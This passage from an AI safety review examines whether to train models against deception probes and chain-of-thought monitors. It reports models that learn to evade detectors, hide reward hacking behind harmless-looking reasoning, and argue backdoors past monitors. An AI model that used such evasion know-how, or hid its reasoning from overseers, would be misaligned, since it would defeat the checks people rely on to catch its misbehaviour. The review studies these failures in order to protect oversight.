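*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) moved the lie detector into the reinforcement learning loop, where its score directly changes the reward or the loss. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues' summary, this training can teach a model to evade the detector, but a strong enough KL penalty or a large enough weight on the probe's penalty prevents this. The KL result agrees with Cundy and Gleave, and the result about the probe's weight agrees with the reward-hacking experiments, in which cheating still earned more reward than not cheating when the penalty was weak.

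### Training that never used the probe

Probes can also fail after training that doesn't use their scores. Jayabahu cites a result from *The Obfuscation Atlas* in which reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered a deception probe's AUROC on data from other domains to an average of 0.376 across four models. The results varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

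An AUROC of 0.376 means that the probe ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly, whereas a probe with no information would score about 0.5. Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals showed that the choice of examples can produce such a reversal, but Jayabahu didn't test whether this explains the result in the *Atlas*. A developer who sees an AUROC below 0.5 should refit the probe on examples of both honest and deceptive behaviour before concluding that the model no longer represents the truth.

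Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, even found more damage from training without a probe than with one. They had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used either a text classifier or probes to choose the least and most toxic reply to each comment, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Afterward, they tested held-out probes, fitted before training but not used in it, and new probes fitted to the trained model.

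| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies | Held-out probes (AUROC) | New probes (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training reduced the share of toxic replies from 23% to 11% when the classifier chose the training pairs, and to 15% when the probes chose them. The probes remained more accurate when they had chosen the pairs. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on pairs chosen by a probe encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads. This explanation seems incomplete, because in both cases DPO shows the model only the replies, not the probe's scores. The two methods differed by only four toxic replies on 100 test comments, and the researchers ran each method only once.

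Wehner and Fritz also tried an attached penalty while fine-tuning the model on toxic comments. The probes used in training ended with AUROCs of 0.942–0.958, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without a penalty. New probes reached 0.957–0.973. So an attached penalty doesn't always ruin a probe, but this one had little effect on behaviour, lowering the share of toxic replies only from 38% to 35%.

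Sometimes a probe still works after training because the model has hardly changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a preliminary test in which reinforcement learning changed the AUROC of harmfulness probes by at most 0.002. But the activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, so the paper draws no conclusion about whether probes survive reinforcement learning. Developers should measure how far the activations moved before being reassured by a stable probe. They should also test the probe on a model trained without the penalty, to separate the penalty's effect from that of ordinary training.

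### Are detached scores safe?

The results for detached scores conflict. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, the original probe lost little accuracy when no gradient flowed through it. Wong and colleagues found representation evasion in every run with a detached probe penalty, and they say this contradicts *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

Even with a detached score, ordinary updates can shift the probe's readings as a side effect. Checking the monitor means measuring how large this shift is and whether it harms the probe.

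One likely reason the results conflict is that the penalty had cheating to act on for longer in Wong and colleagues' runs than in the number game. In the number game, cheating nearly stopped within about ten updates, so few answers still triggered the probe. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the model usually went on hacking, and representation evasion appeared only after hacking had become common. The runs with little hacking fit this explanation only if false alarms triggered the penalty instead.

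Training length may also matter. Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps with a probe on the changing model. Fel and colleagues used at most 150 updates when they computed detached scores on the changing model. In their longer runs without an attached score, they computed the score on a frozen copy, and the original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85 after 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama. Changing the trained model's activations can't improve a score from a frozen copy, so these runs don't show that a detached score on the changing model would be safe for as long.

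The studies also measured different things. Wong and colleagues tracked how far the probe's score fell, while Fel and colleagues mostly tracked how well the score separated two groups, which AUROC measures. If every score falls by 0.24, the AUROC stays the same, but a hack that scored 0.6 drops to 0.36, below a cut-off of 0.48. Lowering the cut-off would fix this, but it wouldn't help if only the hacks' scores had fallen.

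No study has varied these conditions one at a time. A frozen copy is the safest of the three options for preserving the original probe, and an attached score is the riskiest. A developer who uses a detached score on the changing model should regularly test the original probe at its actual cut-off, especially if the probe keeps flagging many answers. If the probe starts to fail, she can stop the run and refit it while she still has examples of the behaviour to label.

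A second linear probe may not provide an independent check. In the toxicity study, the held-out probe had an AUROC of 0.938, slightly below the 0.977 of the probe that had chosen the training pairs. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping an extra monitor out of the labelling process. To catch semantic evasion, that monitor should make different mistakes from the first, since a lie worded to get past one detector may also get past a similar one.

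## Whether to keep internals out of training for the sake of auditing

Training a model on a probe's output can ruin the probe as a detector and may weaken similar detectors. Some researchers conclude that developers should use internals only to audit finished models. Others reply that this would give up a promising training method to protect audits that aren't yet reliable.

### The case for keeping them out

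The objection goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. If training penalises a detector's reading, the reading can fall because the model stops having the unwanted thoughts or because it has them in a form that is harder to detect. Training rewards both changes. In Yudkowsky's words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The argument doesn't establish how much of each change to expect, and much of the later dispute is about this.

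In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turned the argument into a rule. A model produces an output X by some method M, and people inspect M with a technique T. Developers should train only on X, because they use T to find out whether the model is misbehaving. Mowshowitz also worries about indirect influence. Suppose a monitor catches a model exploiting a bug in a programming task, and the developer fixes the bug. The next model then trains on tasks that contain only the bugs the monitor cannot reveal. No gradient flows through the monitor, but its blind spots still affect what the model learns. Audits are meant to lead to changes, so developers cannot avoid this indirect pressure completely, and Mowshowitz asks them to use it sparingly.

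In a comment on Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Bronson Schoen made the narrower argument that internals matter because they are the last detector a developer can hold out of training. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought, and if she trains on that too, she can still check the activations. If she also trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, she has no earlier stage of the computation to check, and the activations may only have stopped revealing the problem.

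### The precedent of written reasoning

Critics can point to an experiment in which this happened one stage later, in the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a reasoning model on realistic coding tasks. The model often cheated, for example by decompiling leftover files that contained the solution. A monitor that read the chain of thought detected the cheating far more accurately than one that had access only to the model's actions.

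The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. According to Mowshowitz, this at first produced a more capable model that hacked no more than the baseline. With further training, the model still hacked fairly often, but its written reasoning looked harmless and the monitor no longer flagged it. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them didn't help much. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models.

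The setup may have made evasion unusually easy. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a review of the arguments on both sides, Josh Levy pointed out that the monitor in these training runs was shown the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits. The model could therefore get past the monitor by changing what it wrote about a hack, without changing the hack. If the monitor had been shown everything, solving the task honestly might have been easier than disguising both the reasoning and the hack.

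An Anthropic study described in the same review supports this. Researchers rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for slipping backdoors into code without alerting a monitor. Against a monitor that saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors. Against one that also saw the reasoning, it used the reasoning to argue that the backdoor was harmless. When both monitors were active, reasoning no longer helped it get backdoors past them. So a combination of detectors can be much harder to evade than either one, at least for a model of that generation.

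Keeping a detector out of training doesn't fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that training on outputs alone can make the reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise this to its reasoning. Also, because the output follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe output more likely, so training reinforces it. Mitrani and colleagues report in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* that models trained against a monitor can also obscure dangerous reasoning in tasks they never trained on. Probes have a similar problem, since ordinary reinforcement learning can shift the activations they read.

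The chain-of-thought precedent only partly applies to activations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) explains that models with today's standard designs can't reason at length without writing the steps down. This makes the chain of thought a good place to look for harms that require complex planning, but not for simpler ones. If a model stops mentioning a hack that needs little reasoning, even a better monitor can't recover it from the text. When training moves a concept to another direction in the activations, though, a new probe can often find it. Activations therefore seem more robust than written reasoning, but an auditor needs examples of the behaviour to build the new probe.

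### The case for using them

Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues that critics hold internals to a stricter standard than other training signals. Every signal is an imperfect measure of what developers want. Human ratings also reward answers that merely look good, yet almost everyone accepts training on them. Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on imperfect measures of behaviour but forbid it for activations. He also thinks internals may help developers train for things that are hard to specify through outputs, such as whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it recognised that it was in training.

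In reply to Schoen, Nanda says that "internals" covers many tools. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear ones may still work. If all probes fail, an auditor might use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Training against one concept may also leave the detectors for others intact. The experiments on harmlessness and the number game partly support him, at least for concepts for which an auditor already has labelled examples.

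Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models but argues that the human brain safely does something similar. People can feel distress merely because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the reward system must respond to something inside the brain's model of the world. Byrnes thinks this doesn't usually corrupt the belief, because prediction errors correct beliefs while rewards change only desires. Believing that the friend is fine would feel better, but the reward doesn't directly train the brain to believe it.

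A language model doesn't separate beliefs from desires, because the same weights hold what it knows and what it tends to do. One commenter suggested using gradient routing so that the probe's reward updates only the weights responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether such weights exist. Byrnes also corrected his own argument, noting that if a system happens to try a form of deception that the probe misses, the reward will reinforce it even if the beliefs stay accurate. A frozen copy can't prevent this semantic evasion either, so the separation would protect the detector better than it would protect the behaviour.

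### Goodfire's answer

The dispute sharpened after Goodfire published its programme for intentional design. Commenters on Nanda's post took the criticism to be that the company planned to sell such methods to the leading AI developers, whose models most need an independent check. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, has replied that these developers are unlikely customers because they could build the methods themselves and would have strong reasons to. But he has not ruled out selling them a training method that meets a high standard of evidence.

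His main proposal is to train with some interpretability tools and test with others. Goodfire argues that the two jobs suit different tools anyway. Readings used in training must be quick and take little compute, because the developer takes them constantly, but she can use much more time and compute to examine the finished model. She might train with SAEs and test with activation oracles, or with AI agents given plenty of time to investigate.

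McGrath acknowledges that the most successful interpretability tools so far share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, and that a change that violates those assumptions could defeat several tools at once. He therefore puts more hope in flexible tools, such as activation oracles, for testing. The essay calls all such solutions hypothetical for now.

### When training on a detector pays

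*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) gives a numerical argument for keeping a detector out of training. Suppose 90% of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. If the developer uses the test only at the end and discards every model that fails, the one she keeps has a 50% chance of being aligned.

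Now suppose she penalises failing the test during training, and a misaligned model can learn to pass it with a tiny change to its weights. Almost every model will then pass, and the chance that hers is aligned stays at about 10%. Keeping the test out of training is clearly better here, but then only 18 models in 100 pass, so she needs between five and six full training runs on average to get one that does.

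*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that the comparison depends on two quantities:

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

Training on the test usually makes the last factor worse, but it may improve the first. MacDermott's example assumes no such improvement. The reply also questions whether a developer can keep coming up with fresh ideas. If several runs fail, her ideas most likely share a flaw, so the next one is less promising than the first seemed.

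The same reasoning applies to a probe. Suppose that 20% of the models a developer trains are bad and her detector catches 90% of those. Then 20% × 10% = 2% of all models are bad and slip through. If training on the detector cuts the share of bad models to 5% but the detector now catches only 30% of them, 5% × 70% = 3.5% slip through. She has made bad models four times rarer, yet more of them escape notice. To break even, the detector must still catch a share d of the bad models such that

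5% × (1 − d) = 2%

which gives d = 60%.

The answer changes slightly if she discards every model the detector flags and trains again until one passes. Assuming no false alarms, 2 of every 82 passing models (2.4%) are bad without training on the detector, and 3.5 of every 98.5 (3.6%) are bad with it. The break-even detection rate falls to 52.5%, because training on the detector also produces more good models.

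Suppose she also has a second detector that she never trains on, and that it catches 80% of bad models, including 80% of those the first one misses.

| | First detector held out | First detector used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad models | 20% | 5% |
| Slip past the first detector | 2% | 3.5% |
| Slip past both | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Slip past both, if training weakens the second detector to 60% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

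The second detector makes both options five times safer, so the break-even point for the first detector stays at 60%. The improvement from the original 2% to 0.7% comes from the second detector rather than from training, since the developer could have had 0.4% by using both detectors only as tests. But the gap between the options has shrunk from 1.5 percentage points to 0.3, and she might accept the extra risk in return for discarding fewer models. If training also weakens the second detector to 60%, the first one has to catch 80% of bad models to break even.

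Nobody knows the real values for a frontier model. The calculation needs the share of bad models that an audit catches, but the experiments so far measured how well probes sort texts. The experiments do suggest that the choice of method matters a great deal. In the harmlessness tests, using a frozen copy barely affected the original probe, while using an attached score ruined it, so the calculation could favour the first method and reject the second.

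### Refitted probes, unreliable audits and the burden of proof

Even Nanda is wary of refitting a probe during training, for example every 100 steps. A developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably fit another one afterwards. If she keeps refitting it, each new probe penalises the concept wherever it has moved, and the model may come to represent the concept in a way that no probe can read. Developers would still have a reason to refit, because it probably makes the penalty more effective, as it did when Libon and colleagues trained models not to help with harmful requests.

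One commenter objected that a concept may just keep moving from one linear direction to another. The short harmlessness runs fit this view, but frequently deleting the concept in Fel and colleagues' toy network pushed it into a nonlinear form. Neither result settles what would happen in a long run on a large model, partly because deletion is harsher than a penalty.

The value of keeping internals out of training also depends on how good the audits are. In February 2026, Nanda wrote that he didn't trust any existing lie detector and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, was still experimental. He thought the only proven use of internals was probes that detect misuse. Since then, natural language autoencoders have given auditors useful leads, but an AI auditor that used them still missed a planted motive in most attempts. An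 audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

This weakens the case for a ban, though critics may want to protect future tools more than present ones. A developer who spoils a detector in one model can leave that detector out of the next model's training. Damage to written reasoning may last longer. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that if a developer uses one model's chains of thought as starting data for its successor, the successor may inherit the misleading habits.

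Schoen also worries about who has to provide evidence. He expects developers to adopt any method that seems to cure reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it obscures the problem. He thinks developers should first have to show that a held-out detector still works. As a precedent, he notes that OpenAI had to publish a paper to make the case against penalising chains of thought.

Nanda answers that outside researchers could easily run the tests for obfuscation, so a developer couldn't hide the problem just by not looking. But he also wants critics to show either that the training method has failed to do what it was meant to do or that the tool it breaks is important. A tool's importance is hard to show while audits are immature, so a developer could meet Nanda's standard today and discover later that she has lost a tool she needs. His standard seems reasonable for research on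 small models, because the experiments are how anyone would learn the risks. Schoen's standard is safer for a frontier model, since the developer has the access needed to test her own detectors.

### What developers say and do

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* says that developers do little or no training against detectors that read activations. It and Redwood say more about how developers treat written reasoning. OpenAI has publicly recommended against putting strong pressure on the chain of thought, and the judge in the reinforcement learning stage of its deliberative alignment method doesn't see the reasoning. An earlier stage does train the model on chains of thought in which another copy of the model reasons about safety rules. Redwood credits OpenAI with apparently not basing rewards on its models' reasoning, and observes that those models often state openly that they intend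 to misbehave.

Anthropic has had more trouble keeping the chain of thought out of training. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed it in fewer than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's chain of thought was also exposed, seemingly because the company hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid such training. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on the chain of thought, so protecting it wasn't a top priority.

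These accidents matter for internals because a held-out detector is useful only if it stays out of training. Redwood estimates that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have caught the larger error. If an error affects 8% of episodes, a sample of 100 would miss it with probability 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. If it affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance of missing it is 99%. Redwood therefore also suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes. A developer could similarly test for leaks from a held-out probe by changing its score and checking whether the reward changes.

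Google DeepMind researchers have studied when training on the chain of thought does harm, and the company uses probes to detect misuse. Nanda wrote in February that he would be very surprised to see internals used in frontier training soon, because they would complicate highly optimised training systems. A commenter thought the necessary changes would take a few days, and Nanda conceded that a detached score would be only fairly annoying to add. A frozen copy, one of the methods that do the least damage to the original probe, should also be among the easier versions to build, since it only has to read finished answers.

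None of these statements commits a developer to keeping activations out of training. A company could fully follow OpenAI's recommendation on written reasoning and still use a deception probe's output as a reward.

### Proposed compromises

The simplest compromise is to reserve some detectors for auditing, as McGrath proposes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that it matters how much their failures overlap with those of the detectors used in training. Pairing a probe with a judge that reads the model's actions would probably work better than pairing two linear probes, because a change in the activations can't fool the judge and a change in wording might not fool the probe.

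Developers could also limit which concepts they train on. Nanda expects that using internals to teach a model to write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture would do little harm to audits. He is less sure about reward hacking, because training against it could make deception in general harder to detect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes training against reward hacking and careless work but not against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. It says a developer who catches a model scheming should normally not deploy it. Critics worry that training to fix everyday product problems could gradually remove the evidence that would reveal scheming.

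Research on written reasoning suggests a way to decide when training on internals is risky. According to the review, Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind classified rewards for the chain of thought by their relation to the reward for the output. Rewards that conflicted with the output reward made the reasoning harder to monitor. They predicted that unrelated rewards would do no harm and that aligned rewards would help. If this holds for activations, using a probe to penalise reward hacking is risky wherever hacking still earns reward. Closing the loophole first would help keep the probe reliable as well as discourage the hacking.

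A third proposal, from *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, is to allow training on internals only once, at the very end, with no training for capabilities during or after it. Otherwise, according to the essay, later training would produce new misbehaviour from whatever the detector had missed, and repeated rounds would select for the best-hidden misbehaviour. The developer would run safety evaluations on the model from before this final stage and make both versions equally available.

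This would preserve an unspoiled model to audit, but evasion can also develop within a single stage, as it did in several of the reward-hacking runs. Testing the earlier version also can't reveal faults that the last stage introduces, so the developer would have to test both versions. The essay expresses doubt that a company would withdraw both if the earlier one failed.

Finally, developers could publish what training did to their detectors. The Frontier Model Forum recommends standard evaluations of how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning, with the results in the documents that accompany a release. A similar report on internals could list which detectors the developers used in training and which they reserved, with each one's hit and false-alarm rates before and after training. Developers would also need models they know to be bad, such as ones deliberately trained to have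 a hidden motive, because the break-even calculation depends on how many of those the audit still catches.
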